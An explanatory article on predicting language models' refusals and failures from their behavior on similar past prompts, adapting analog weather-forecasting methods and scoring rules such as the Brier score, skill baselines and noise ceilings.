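# Predicting a model's behavior on new inputs from its behavior on similar past inputs

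## Forecasting from similar past cases, in weather and in AI

Analog forecasting predicts the outcome of a new case from the recorded outcomes of the most similar past cases. Meteorologists developed it to forecast the weather. To forecast the behavior of an artificial intelligence (AI) model such as a chatbot, the forecaster needs an archive of past inputs and the model's response to each. The forecaster uses it to predict what the model will do with a new input, such as whether it will answer correctly, answer wrongly, refuse, or do something its developer has forbidden.

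Suppose that someone is about to type a prompt into a chatbot: "How do I open my neighbor's garage door without the remote?" Nobody has sent the model exactly this prompt before. The five most similar prompts in the archive, in this invented example, are these:

| Past prompt | Similarity to the new prompt | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| How can I open my garage door if I lost the remote? | 0.91 | Answered |
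| How do I get into my neighbor's shed without a key? | 0.88 | Refused |
| How do burglars open garage doors? | 0.84 | Refused |
| How do I program a universal garage remote? | 0.80 | Answered |
| My neighbor is locked out of his garage. What can he do? | 0.77 | Answered |

The model refused two of the five similar prompts, so the analog forecast is a 40 percent chance of refusal. A forecaster who used only the closest prompt would have said zero, and one who used the closest three would have said 67 percent. The closest prompt concerns the user's own garage, which may be the only detail that affects whether the model refuses.

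### The method step by step

The archive comes first. For each past prompt it holds an outcome, written y, which is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it did not. (For a forecast of right and wrong answers, y would be 1 for a right answer.)

Next, a separate program turns every prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, arranged so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. Such lists commonly run to hundreds or thousands of numbers. One can picture each list as an arrow from a common origin, and the usual measure of likeness between two arrows u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

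s = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (length of u × length of v)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The forecaster computes it between the new prompt and everything in the archive, keeps the k prompts with the highest values, and averages their outcomes:

p = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₖyₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here p is the forecast probability and each w is a weight. Statisticians call this procedure k-nearest neighbors, or kNN. With equal weights, the forecast is the 40 percent above. Weighting each prompt by its similarity makes it 1.72 / 4.20, or 41 percent.

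Meteorologists often use weights that fall more steeply with distance. In *Probability Distributions for Analog-To-Target Distances* (2021), a study of how close the best matches in an archive are likely to be, Platzer, Yiou and colleagues gave a past case at distance r the weight exp(−r²/2λ²), where λ is the median distance among the chosen cases. For embeddings scaled to length one, the distance is the square root of 2 − 2s, and the garage forecast with these weights is 42 percent. The choice of k affects this forecast far more than the weighting, which hardly changes it.

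Forecasts are noisier when k is small. If the model's true chance of refusing were 30 percent on every neighbor, the average of five recorded outcomes would typically miss that figure by about 20 percentage points, and the average of fifty by about 6. But a larger k also brings in less relevant cases, and the fiftieth neighbor may be a question about garage door insulation. Platzer and colleagues report that weather forecasters usually use a few tens of cases.

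### One input or a whole population

Five outcomes can differ even if the model's tendency is the same on each prompt, because a language model's replies normally involve some randomness. The model writes its reply piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on another. An archive entry records one draw from a probability distribution, and someone would have to run the prompt many times to estimate the distribution itself.

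This affects what a forecast can achieve. An instance forecast gives the probability of a behavior on one particular input, such as the probability that the model refuses a given prompt. If the model refuses that prompt 30 times in 100, the perfect instance forecast is 30 percent, even though the model will still answer seven times in ten.

A rate forecast predicts how often a behavior will occur across a population of inputs. Suppose the model will receive 10,000 prompts next week and refuse 500 of them. A forecaster who gives every prompt a 5 percent chance of refusal has the rate exactly right but hasn't identified which prompts the model will refuse. Always forecasting the long-run average is called a base-rate forecast, and it is the trivial baseline that an instance forecast must beat to show skill.

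Averaging the forecasts for individual prompts over a population gives a forecast of how often a behavior will occur in that population. Averaging largely cancels random errors but not shared ones. If every new prompt differs from the archive in the same way, the error this causes remains in full in the average.

The kind of forecast a person needs depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release a model often needs only a rate. A hospital that wants to pass only the risky questions to a human needs to know which questions are risky.

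### The search for a good match in the weather

Weather forecasters began using analogs, or similar past cases, early on, when they had few other methods. Benjamin, Brown and colleagues, in *100 Years of Progress in Forecasting and NWP Applications* (2019), describe the forecasting of a century ago as an "empirical, analog-based process with little skill". (NWP stands for numerical weather prediction, in which a computer solves the equations that govern the atmosphere.) The paper also describes how three teams of forecasters advised the Allied command in June 1944 on when to land in Normandy. The group as a whole correctly advised against 5 June, but Irving Krick's team, which used only analogs, disagreed. A single forecast, however important, is little evidence about a method.

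The meteorologist Edward Lorenz ran a more telling trial in 1969. He wanted to know how fast two nearly identical states of the atmosphere drift apart, because that speed limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. He looked for such pairs in five years of twice-daily maps, which showed the heights at which the air pressure falls to three chosen values at about 1,000 points over the Northern Hemisphere. He found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones," as quoted by Platzer and colleagues.

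A longer archive helps a little. Liddle, Moosmüller and Lewis (2023), in *System Predictability Assessed by Low Wavenumber Fourier Components and Analogue Pair Progression*, repeated the search on 38 winters, with heights at the same three pressures. The closest pair of maps they found had a root-mean-square height difference of 72.7 meters, nearly half the 155.2 meters between unrelated winter maps.

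*Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case* (2014), an article on the US government site climate.gov, cites a 1994 calculation by Huug van den Dool. He found that it would take about 10^30 years of records, far longer than the universe's age of roughly 10^10 years, to find two flow patterns over the Northern Hemisphere that match to within the error of the observations.

### Why the archive has to be so large

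The reasoning behind such numbers is short. Take a state that can vary in d independent ways, and let a be the chance that two states picked at random agree closely enough in any one of them. The chance that they agree in all of them is a multiplied by itself d times, or a^d. With L states in the archive, the chance of at least one match is 1 − (1 − a^d)^L. Setting this to 95 percent and solving for L gives, when a^d is small,

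L ≈ 3 / a^d

If a is one in ten (chosen for easy arithmetic), the forecaster needs 300 archived states for two independent dimensions, 300,000 for five, 30 billion for ten, and 3 × 10^30 for thirty.

The same relation answers a more practical question: given the archive one has, how close will the best matches be? Platzer and colleagues derive the full probability distribution of the distances and find that the k-th nearest case lies, on average, at a distance proportional to

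(k / L)^(1/d)

To halve the distance at a given k, a forecaster must therefore multiply the archive by 2^d, which means four times as many cases in two dimensions and about a thousand times as many in ten. The researchers illustrate this growth with two artificial weather-like systems, one of about 8 dimensions and one of about 12. They needed an archive 100 times larger for the second system to keep the density equal, though its dimension was only 1.5 times as high.

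Finding many good matches is even harder than finding one. In their example, an archive of 10,000 cases yields one sufficiently close match for a system with ten dimensions. To get 25 matches that close from the same archive, a forecaster must first simplify the description of the state to six dimensions.

The size of the archive needed depends on the number of independent ways in which the cases vary, which can be far below the number of coordinates used to describe them. The 12-variable system has about 8 dimensions, and the 20-variable one has about 12. So using an embedding of 1,000 numbers does not by itself mean that the archive needs 3 × 10^1000 prompts.

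An archive's owner can estimate d from the distances alone, since the distance to the kth-nearest prompt grows as k^(1/d). If the 32nd-nearest prompt is twice as far away as the nearest, d is about 5. If it is only 1.4 times as far, d is about 10. The calculation requires a true distance, such as the square root of 2 − 2s from above, not the raw similarity. In a space of very many dimensions, the nearest and farthest cases lie at almost the same distance, so the nearest case is barely more similar to the new one than the others are.

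Dimension also affects the choice of k. In both artificial systems, short-range forecasts were worst with only 5 analogs, which are too few to remove the noise. Using more than 25 made the forecasts worse again in 8 dimensions, where additional cases are noticeably farther away. In 12 dimensions, using 15 cases or 75 made no real difference because they were all about equally distant.

### Smaller regions, fewer variables

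If a hemisphere has too many dimensions, the obvious remedy is to match a smaller area. Van den Dool had already shown in 1989 that the record usually contains several good analogs for a circle of about 900 kilometers radius. His short-range forecasts from these analogs beat a persistence forecast, which assumes that conditions will stay as they last were. He also found that his forecasts tended to be poor where the analogs differed widely from one another.

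Forecasters can match past weather over a small region because distant weather takes time to arrive. To predict tomorrow's rain in Washington, D.C., they can ignore the winds over Siberia, and if they want only the surface temperature, they may be able to ignore most other quantities too. Similarly, prompts to an AI model could be compared only on the features relevant to the behavior being predicted. In the garage example, the similarity measure should give great weight to who owns the door, which a general-purpose embedding won't necessarily do.

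Using fewer variables does not always make the method work. The climate.gov article gives an example from 2014, when forecasters were waiting to see whether El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, would develop. It compares years on a single quantity, the sea surface temperature in one region over the previous 13 months, with more weight on recent months, and picks the six most similar years since 1950. El Niño developed the following winter in three of those cases but not in the other three. For the coming January, the six cases gave temperatures from 0.3°C below normal to 1.4°C above.

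That spread was somewhat narrower than six randomly chosen years would have given, so the analogs carried some information. But the best ocean and atmosphere models and the best statistical models had an even narrower spread, and *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case* gives this as one reason why forecasters have largely abandoned pure analog systems. The well-observed record was only about 60 years long. The article also objects that someone has to choose which variables to match, over what period and how closely, and that different choices can yield different forecasts, a problem that applies well beyond the Pacific.

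### Matching forecasts instead of skies

Analogs came back into use as a way to correct the computer models that had replaced them. In *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasts Based on Reforecast Analogs* (2006), Hamill and Whitaker relied on the fact that a weather model makes similar errors in similar situations. They used forecasts for every day from 1979 to 2003, all produced by the same unchanged 1998 version of a US global model.

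To forecast rain for a given place and day, researchers took a weather model's prediction at 16 grid points around the place and searched the other years, at about the same season, for the days when the model had predicted the most similar patterns. Then they looked up how much rain had fallen on those days. If it had exceeded some threshold on 30 percent of them, they forecast a 30 percent chance of exceeding it. This is the kNN formula with equal weights. Because the archive pairs the model's predictions with what happened, the method doesn't require the weather itself to repeat.

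The raw alternative was to run the model 15 times from slightly different starting conditions and count the runs that gave heavy rain, so 3 out of 15 meant a 20 percent chance. The analog forecasts had a much higher skill score, which is the share of a baseline forecast's error that a forecast removes. But they were not much better than logistic regression, which fits a single S-shaped curve to all the past data without searching for similar days. Both methods learned from 25 years of records how often rain had followed a given prediction, and most of the gain over the raw forecasts seems to have come from this rather than from matching similar days.

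Delle Monache, Eckel and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic weather prediction with an analog ensemble*, estimated forecast uncertainty with just one run of the weather model for the day being forecast, where others had used many. Their method finds the past predictions most similar to the current one and uses the observations matched to those predictions as the range of possible outcomes.

The AI counterpart would be to match new prompts to past ones using the outputs of an existing predictor. Suppose another program has given a new prompt a score of 0.7 for risk of refusal. The forecaster can look up similar past prompts with similar scores and see how many of them the model refused.

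### What carries over to AI

A kNN forecast uses the same formula for refusals as for rain, and an archive of prompts becomes sparser with each added dimension, just as an archive of weather maps does.

AI forecasters have a large advantage over weather forecasters because they can rerun past cases and create new ones. Anyone with access to a model can give it an old prompt a hundred times and count the refusals. They can also add cases where the archive has few, by writing ten new prompts similar to the one of interest and recording the responses. Weather forecasters cannot restore the atmosphere of 6 June 1944 and run it again, and they have to wait years for new cases to accumulate.

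Weather and AI also differ in how long small differences have to grow. Liddle and colleagues report Lorenz's estimate that small differences between two states of the atmosphere double in about two and a half days. Even an excellent analog therefore eventually stops being useful for a forecast. A model's single reply to a prompt ends before small differences have had long to grow. They have more opportunity to grow when a model works as an agent through hundreds of steps, each depending on the last.

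The harder problem is that the system that produced the archive changes. Platzer and colleagues assume a system whose long-run statistics stay fixed, and they note that climate change violates this assumption. Hamill and Whitaker could keep one model frozen for their whole archive, though this meant using an outdated one, and they warn that a longer record may not help if the climate is changing. AI developers replace their models far faster than the climate changes, often within months, and a new model may refuse what the old one answered. Users also adapt to a model's behavior, whereas rain does not respond to forecasts. People reword refused requests and share wordings that get through, so next month's prompts differ from last month's partly because of how the model behaved.

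Researchers have drawn four competing lessons from all this. Some think analog forecasting is sound, and that a model's behavior on the most similar past inputs is the best available guide to its behavior on a new one. Others would run the past inputs on the new model and observe what it does now. A third group would set similarity aside, measure how much of each ability a task demands and how much the model has, and predict success or failure by comparing the two. A fourth group thinks the best evidence comes from the model itself, and that forecasters should ask it what it would do or predict its behavior from its internal activity.

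## How to tell whether a forecast of model behavior has skill

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began forecasting, twice a day, whether tornadoes would strike in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gathered the results for March, April and May into one table:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
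|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6 percent of the time. Two months after Finley published his results, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2 percent of the time.

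Finley's forecasts did have some skill, though. A tornado occurred on 28 percent of the occasions when he forecast one and on less than 1 percent of the others. The percentage of correct forecasts obscures this difference because most of the total comes from the 2,680 occasions when he forecast no tornado and none occurred.

Three writers proposed better measures within six months. Gilbert subtracted the hits that a forecaster would get by luck, which gave Finley 0.216 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley predicted and subtracted the share of occasions without a tornado on which he raised a false alarm, which gave 0.523. A formula by the mathematician M. H. Doolittle gave 0.142. All three scores come from the same table, so a score means little to a reader who doesn't know what it measures.

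Many failures of AI models are far rarer than Finley's tornadoes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, found disallowed extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4. A forecaster who always predicted no extremist content would be right 99.995 percent of the time but would miss every failure.

### The Brier score

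The usual remedy is to ask for probabilities and score those. The Brier score is the average of (f − y)² over all forecasts, where f is the forecast probability of a refusal and y is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, and one who is always completely confident in the wrong outcome scores 1.

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version counted the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately and added them, so it ran from 0 to 2. He complained that forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system", by which he meant choosing the forecast that would score well over the one they believed. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do this.

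A line of algebra shows that he found one. Suppose the true chance of a refusal is p. The squared error is (1 − f)² with probability p and f² with probability 1 − p, so on average it is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is smallest when f equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The other term, p(1 − p), comes from the randomness of the outcome.

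Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper, meaning that a forecaster can get a better expected score by reporting something other than the true probability. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, analyzes one such score, the average distance between forecast and outcome. Its expected value is p + f(1 − 2p), where p is the true probability, f is the forecast, and lower is better. If the true chance of a refusal is 10 percent, the forecaster gets the best expected score by forecasting zero, much as always forecasting "no tornado" gives high accuracy when tornadoes are rare.

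They also point out that squared probabilities are hard to read, so they take the square root of the Brier score, subtract it from 1 and multiply by 100. Always saying 50 percent then scores 50, and perfect forecasts score 100. This scale is easier to explain, but it doesn't adjust for how rare a behavior is. If a behavior occurs in 4.6 of 100,000 replies, a forecaster who always says "never" scores 99.3.

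### From score to skill

With Brier scores, the skill of a forecast is

skill = 1 − (forecast's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

A skill of 0 means that the forecast did no better than the baseline, and a negative skill means that it did worse.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 prompts and refuses 100 of them. An analog forecaster gives 100 of the prompts a 60 percent chance of refusal, and the model refuses 60 of those. The forecaster gives the other 900 a 4.4 percent chance, and the model refuses 40.

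| Forecast | What the model did | Prompts | Squared error for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Refused | 60 | 0.160 | 9.60 |
| 0.6 | Answered | 40 | 0.360 | 14.40 |
| 0.044 | Refused | 40 | 0.914 | 36.56 |
| 0.044 | Answered | 860 | 0.002 | 1.66 |

The total is 62.22, so the Brier score is 0.062. A base-rate forecast of 10 percent for every prompt would have scored 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090. The skill is therefore 1 − 0.062/0.090, or 0.31. Well over half of the remaining error comes from the 40 refusals that the forecaster thought unlikely.

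A forecaster who turned these probabilities into yes-or-no predictions would have been right 92 percent of the time by the older measure, compared with 90 percent for always predicting an answer. The analog forecast looks almost worthless by that measure.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of the Finley affair, showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. As Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe explain, the split comes from grouping cases by the probability that the forecaster issued. In the example there are two groups, the prompts that got 60 percent and those that got 4.4 percent. Then

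Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap between what the forecaster said for a group and how often the event happened in it. (Lower is better, despite the name.) The model refused 60 percent of the prompts in one group and 4.44 percent in the other, so here it is practically zero.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between how often the event happened in each group and the overall rate. Here it is 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0.044 − 0.1)², or 0.028.
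- Uncertainty is the overall rate times one minus itself, here 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090. It depends only on the outcomes, and it equals the score of the base-rate forecast.

So the score is 0 − 0.028 + 0.090 = 0.062, as before.

Separating reliability from resolution is useful because problems with each need different fixes. If the forecaster had said 90 percent where the example has 60, reliability would have worsened to 0.009 and skill would have fallen from 0.31 to 0.21. The forecaster can easily fix this by looking up past forecasts of 90 percent, seeing that the model refused only 60 percent of those prompts, and forecasting 60 percent instead from then on. Poor resolution is harder to fix because the forecaster needs a better way of telling one prompt from another.

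Finley's forecasts are an extreme case of the fixable kind. Read as probabilities of 1 and 0, they have a Brier score of 0.034, against 0.018 for the base rate, which is a skill of −0.90. Replacing his "tornado" with 28 percent and his "no tornado" with 0.85 percent raises the skill to +0.14. This matches Doolittle's 0.142 because Doolittle's formula, worked out 65 years before Brier's paper, is equivalent to resolution divided by uncertainty.

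### Skill that comes from knowing the topic

Back to the 1,000 prompts. Suppose 200 of them concern a sensitive topic, such as breaking into buildings, and the model refuses 70 of these. It refuses 30 of the other 800. A forecaster who knows nothing but the topic would say 35 percent for the sensitive prompts and 3.75 percent for the rest. This forecaster's Brier score is

0.2 × 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.0375 × 0.9625 = 0.074

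Against this baseline, the skill of the analog forecast falls from 0.31 to 0.16, even though the forecast itself hasn't changed. The topic alone would have given more than half of the forecast's improvement over the base rate.

In the classic demonstration of this effect, *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagine two small islands in a global ocean where no forecast can do better than each island's long-run average. They simulated 40,000 days of weather on each island and drew forecasts at random from that island's own climate. When they pooled the two islands and computed skill in the usual way, it was positive, and it rose as the islands' climates grew further apart. The pooled baseline ignored the difference between the islands, so the forecasts scored better than the baseline just by reflecting the climate of the right island.

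Pooling prompts from different topics can also make a forecast look skillful when it only reflects each topic's refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of the prompts on one topic and 10 percent on another, with equally many prompts on each. A forecaster who predicts those rates gets a Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for predicting the pooled base rate of 50 percent. That is a skill of 0.64, even though the forecaster has no idea which prompts within a topic the model will refuse. Analog forecasts are especially prone to this problem because a new prompt's nearest neighbors will mostly share its topic.

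Hamill and Juras recommend analyzing each group separately where the base rates differ. For a single score, they suggest either using each group's own rate as the baseline, as above, or computing skill within each group and averaging the results. These two methods can give different results. In the refusal example, the 200 sensitive prompts account for 61 percent of the topic baseline's error, so the pooled skill mostly reflects how well the forecaster did on them. Averaging the groups' skills by number of prompts gives the sensitive prompts a weight of 20 percent.

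### A ladder of baselines

Someone who wants to know whether similar past cases improve a forecast should compare it with every simpler forecast that was available at the time. For AI behavior, these simpler forecasts can be put in a rough order.

The easiest baseline to beat is a forecast of 50 percent every time. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) reports results from a competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, on predicting whether AI systems will answer the questions of an unseen test correctly. Before seeing any of a system's graded answers, the paper's predictor scored 0.199, against 0.25 for a 50 percent guess, which is a skill of 0.20. But if the systems had answered 70 percent of the questions correctly (a figure chosen for illustration), a forecaster who knew only that percentage would have scored 0.21, and the predictor's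 skill against this baseline would have been only 0.05. Nobody knew the percentage in advance, though, and estimating it was part of the task.

The next baseline up always forecasts the overall base rate. This rate should come from the archive, since no forecaster could have known the rate in the test set. The choice between the two rates often makes little difference to the score. In an example of Brier's, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10, and a forecaster who always said 20 percent instead of 30 would have had a Brier score only 0.01 worse on today's scale.

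The next baseline is the topic rate. Topics can be divided more or less finely, and with fine enough topics this baseline becomes an analog forecast itself.

A persistence forecast uses the previous model's refusal or failure rate as the prediction for the new model. Williams and colleagues included this forecast among their baselines. It can be hard to beat when a developer changes little between versions.

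For a forecast about a single prompt, the average result of other models on that prompt can serve as a baseline. If nine out of ten other models answer a question correctly, the model being forecast probably will too. This average measures how hard the question is for models in general, so a forecaster who beats it must know something about this model in particular. The baseline requires the other models' results on the same prompt, which may mean running them all.

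Which of the last two is harder to beat probably depends on the behavior. Different models tend to get the same mathematics questions wrong, but whether a model refuses a request depends on its developer's policy, which the developer's previous model is more likely to share than other developers' models are.

*Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (Żatuchin, 2026) provides a real ladder of this kind. Żatuchin, who works at Rankfor.AI, asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro which business software to buy, using 54 versions of nine basic questions, and forecast whether each answer would name a given brand. He fixed the forecasts in September 2026 and scored them on answers he collected 30 days later. The last column gives the best forecast's skill with each of the other forecasts as the baseline.

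| Forecast based on | Brier score | Skill of the best forecast against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always 50 percent) | 0.250 | 0.89 |
| Overall rate of mentions | 0.236 | 0.89 |
| Rate for the brand | 0.100 | 0.73 |
| A smaller Gemini model's three answers to the same question | 0.076 | 0.65 |
| The same model's six earlier answers to the same question | 0.027 | – |

Reporting a skill of 0.89 here would be accurate, but knowing the brand accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement over the overall rate. The forecast in the best row was possible only because the questions were exact repeats. A new question has no earlier answers, so the forecaster has to use the brand's rate or answers to similar questions.

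### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect forecaster won't reach a skill of 1 if the model's behavior is partly random. If the model refuses a prompt with probability p, someone who knows p exactly will still have an average squared error of p(1 − p) on that prompt. That error is 0.25 for a prompt the model refuses half the time, 0.09 for one it refuses 10 percent of the time, and 0 for one it never or always refuses.

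Suppose that in the running example the model refuses 125 of the prompts 80 percent of the time and never refuses the other 875. That gives 100 refusals on average. A perfect forecast would give the two groups probabilities of 0.8 and 0, and would score 0.125 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.020. The highest possible skill against the base rate is then 1 − 0.020/0.090, or 0.78, and the analog forecast's 0.31 is 40 percent of that.

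Running each prompt twice is enough to estimate the ceiling, which is the perfect forecaster's score. Two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the estimate is half the share of prompts on which they disagree. In the example, they would disagree on 4 percent of the prompts. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes a similar procedure for numerical answers, in which the researchers reran 200 test prompts with a different random seed and used the differences between the paired answers to measure the noise.

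A forecaster can also be scored against refusal rates instead of single replies. If someone ran every prompt enough times to know its refusal rate exactly, the 0.020 of noise would disappear from both scores. The analog forecast would then score 0.042 and the base rate 0.070, for a skill of 0.40. Both methods are legitimate, but their results aren't comparable. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) has ten sampled responses for each question and model configuration. It scores every response separately and notes that averaging the ten first would change the criterion.

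Rates measured over a limited number of runs contain noise. At 100 runs, chance alone gives a measured rate a standard deviation of up to 0.05, according to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026). This noise is largest for rates near one half, so without a correction, a perfectly stable model that refuses half the time looks less stable than one that nearly always refuses.

Limits on the information available to the forecaster can lower the maximum skill further. *Vision Is Not Overhead* (2026) studies a technique in which a fast program drafts several words ahead and the main model accepts some of them. A predictor given only one measure of uncertainty could explain at most 11 to 19 percent of the variation in how many drafted pieces of text the model accepts, depending on the task. An analog forecaster has the same kind of limit. If an embedding places "my garage" and "my neighbor's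 garage" at the same point, no choice of k will let the forecaster tell them apart, however predictable the model is.

Errors in the records matter too. In large archives, another program usually decides whether each reply counts as a refusal or as misbehavior. Żatuchin's automatic labels agreed with a human coder in 298 of 300 cases. That is accurate enough when the model names a brand in more than a third of cases, but far too inaccurate for measuring rare failures. Even a grader that wrongly flagged only one harmless reply in 1,000 would report about 100 false cases per 100,000 replies, roughly twenty times the rate of extremist content that Williams and colleagues measured.

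### When another score works better

The Brier score is a poor way to evaluate forecasts of very small probabilities. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would produce extremist content in 1.3 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 4.6. A developer would care about an error of that size. Yet forecasting 1.3 per 100,000 for every reply would give a Brier score only 0.002 percent worse than forecasting the correct rate.

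The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. It is also proper. It depends on ratios between probabilities, and the same mistake makes it about 5 percent worse. When a failure happens, a forecast that gave it a chance of one in 1,000 scores 6.9, a forecast of one in 100,000 scores 11.5, and a forecast of zero scores infinity. The Brier score treats the first two almost alike.

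That last property is awkward for k-nearest neighbors, since the forecast is zero whenever none of the neighbors refused. Williams and colleagues handle zero counts by adding half a case to both the events and the non-events, so that K events in N trials become (K + ½)/(N + 1). With this correction, a forecast from fifty neighbors is about 1 percent when none of them refused. It can never go lower, so it cannot express a risk of 5 in 100,000.

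For rate forecasts, the easiest measure to interpret is the multiplicative error, which is the larger of the forecast and observed rates divided by the smaller. The extremist content forecast was off by a factor of 3.5. Williams and colleagues use this measure in most of their paper because they care about large misjudgments of how common a harm will be. For formal comparisons with baselines, they use a version of the log score, which suits statistical tests better.

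Correlation measures how closely forecasts rise and fall with outcomes, regardless of their level. A forecaster who put every failure rate at a tenth of its true value would have a perfect correlation. Correlation is a reasonable choice when someone will rescale the forecasts anyway, or only needs to know which failures are more common than others.

Ranking measures also ignore the overall level of the forecasts. The most common one, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen answered one, with ties counting half. It is 0.78 in the running example, and would still be 0.78 if the forecaster halved every probability. This kind of score suits the hospital that passes only its riskiest questions to a human. It also suits a router, which sends each query to the model most likely to handle it best, so *The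 Routing Plateau* (2026) reports how often predictors rank correct models above incorrect ones.

Ranking measures can mislead in two ways. Hamill and Juras found that pooling inflates them, as it does the Brier skill score. With the two topics above, refused at 90 and 10 percent, a forecaster who knows only the topic gets an area under the ROC curve of 0.90. Ranking measures can also be high when most alarms are false. Finley's area is 0.76, although 72 of his 100 tornado warnings were false alarms.

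### Near-duplicates in the archive

Every score above assumes that the test prompts are new. But people resend prompts with small changes, and test sets often contain several versions of one question. If the forecaster randomly splits these prompts into an archive and a test set, many test prompts will have a near-copy in the archive, and forecasting the model's behavior on them is little more than looking up what it did before.

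Near-copies of test prompts in the archive can greatly inflate a forecaster's measured skill. Suppose that always forecasting the base rate scores 0.090, and that the forecaster scores the same on new prompts. If 30 percent of the test prompts have near-copies in the archive and the forecaster scores 0.020 on those, its overall score is 0.069, for a skill of 0.23.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that some records of a model's internal activity were nearly or exactly identical, and a random split put copies in both the training and test sets. A predictor could then get high accuracy by matching copies. The remedy was to group near-duplicates before splitting the data and keep each group in one set.

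Leakage can also lower a score. The data in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) consisted of pairs of near-copies with opposite labels. When a random split put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, the predictor tended to give the second the same label as the first, and accuracy was 24 percent, far worse than guessing. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised accuracy to 56 percent. Such pairs could also mislead an analog forecaster, and the two questions about opening a garage door without the remote may be an example.

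Some researchers report how close each test item comes to the archive. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026), none of the 110 test questions had a similarity of 0.8 or more with any training question or piece of subtitle text, on any of four measures. A fixed threshold suits analog forecasting less well, because the method needs close matches. In the garage example, a cutoff of 0.8 would have removed four of the five neighbors. Reporting skill separately for test prompts with very close, fairly close and distant matches is more informative. Whether to count the prompts with close matches depends on how the forecast will be used. For example, skill on near-repeats is useful if they will make up a third of next week's prompts.

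Near-duplicates within the test set make a skill estimate look more certain than it is. With 1,000 unrelated prompts, the skill of 0.31 in the running example has a standard error of about 0.05. If the 1,000 prompts were 100 prompts in ten wordings each, the standard error could be as high as 0.16, and the skill would then be only about two standard errors from zero. Żatuchin allowed for this by treating the 648 outcomes in each round as nine families of related questions when he calculated the uncertainty.

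When the predictor is itself a language model, the copies may be in its training data, where the forecaster can't look for them. Shan and colleagues asked the model Claude to estimate how well named AI systems would do on various tests. On seven tests, its estimates explained 50 to 89 percent of the differences between systems, but all the tests and systems predated the end of Claude's training data. On eight tests released later, Claude ordered pairs of systems correctly only 2 percentage points more often than a forecaster would by assuming that newer systems are better, a difference small enough to be chance. Forecasters can rule out this kind of leakage by fixing their forecasts before the outcomes exist, as Żatuchin did.

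## The case for predicting from similar past inputs

Analog forecasting is plausible because a small change to a question usually makes little difference to how a language model handles it. A model that can multiply 23 by 47 can usually multiply 24 by 46, and one that refuses to explain how to get into a neighbor's shed will probably also refuse if asked about a barn. If behavior is this regular, a forecaster with a large archive of the model's past behavior and a good measure of similarity can predict what the model will do without a theory of why it does it.

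That is a considerable advantage, because nobody has a complete theory of this kind. The method works on any recorded behavior, even if the developer keeps the model's inner workings secret. Each forecast also comes with its evidence, so anyone who doubts the 40 percent chance of refusal in the garage example can read the five prompts behind it and decide whether they are relevant. A new case improves the archive as soon as someone adds it, while a trained predictor needs retraining.

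All this depends on how regular behavior really is, which researchers have to measure.

### Yes-or-no questions about personality

*Measuring Predictability of Persona Evaluations* (Ho, April 2024) was an early attempt to forecast how language models would answer questions about their own character. Ho used nine sets of questions that Anthropic had written to measure traits such as agreeableness, political leaning and appetite for risk. Each question asked whether the model would make a particular statement, such as "It's important to be kind to others". The models ranged from the very small flan-t5-small to GPT-4-turbo, and all are now long out of date.

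To forecast a model's answer, Ho found the most similar statements in the same set and averaged the model's responses to them, weighted by similarity. This is the kNN formula, except that each response measured how strongly the model leaned toward an answer, as the logarithm of the probability it gave that answer, rather than being a 1 or a 0.

The forecasts correlated strongly with the actual responses across a wide range of models, and averaging three or five neighbors worked slightly better than using one. But the sets contained many paraphrases. The nearest neighbor typically had a similarity of about 0.9, so the forecaster was often looking up the model's answer to nearly the same statement.

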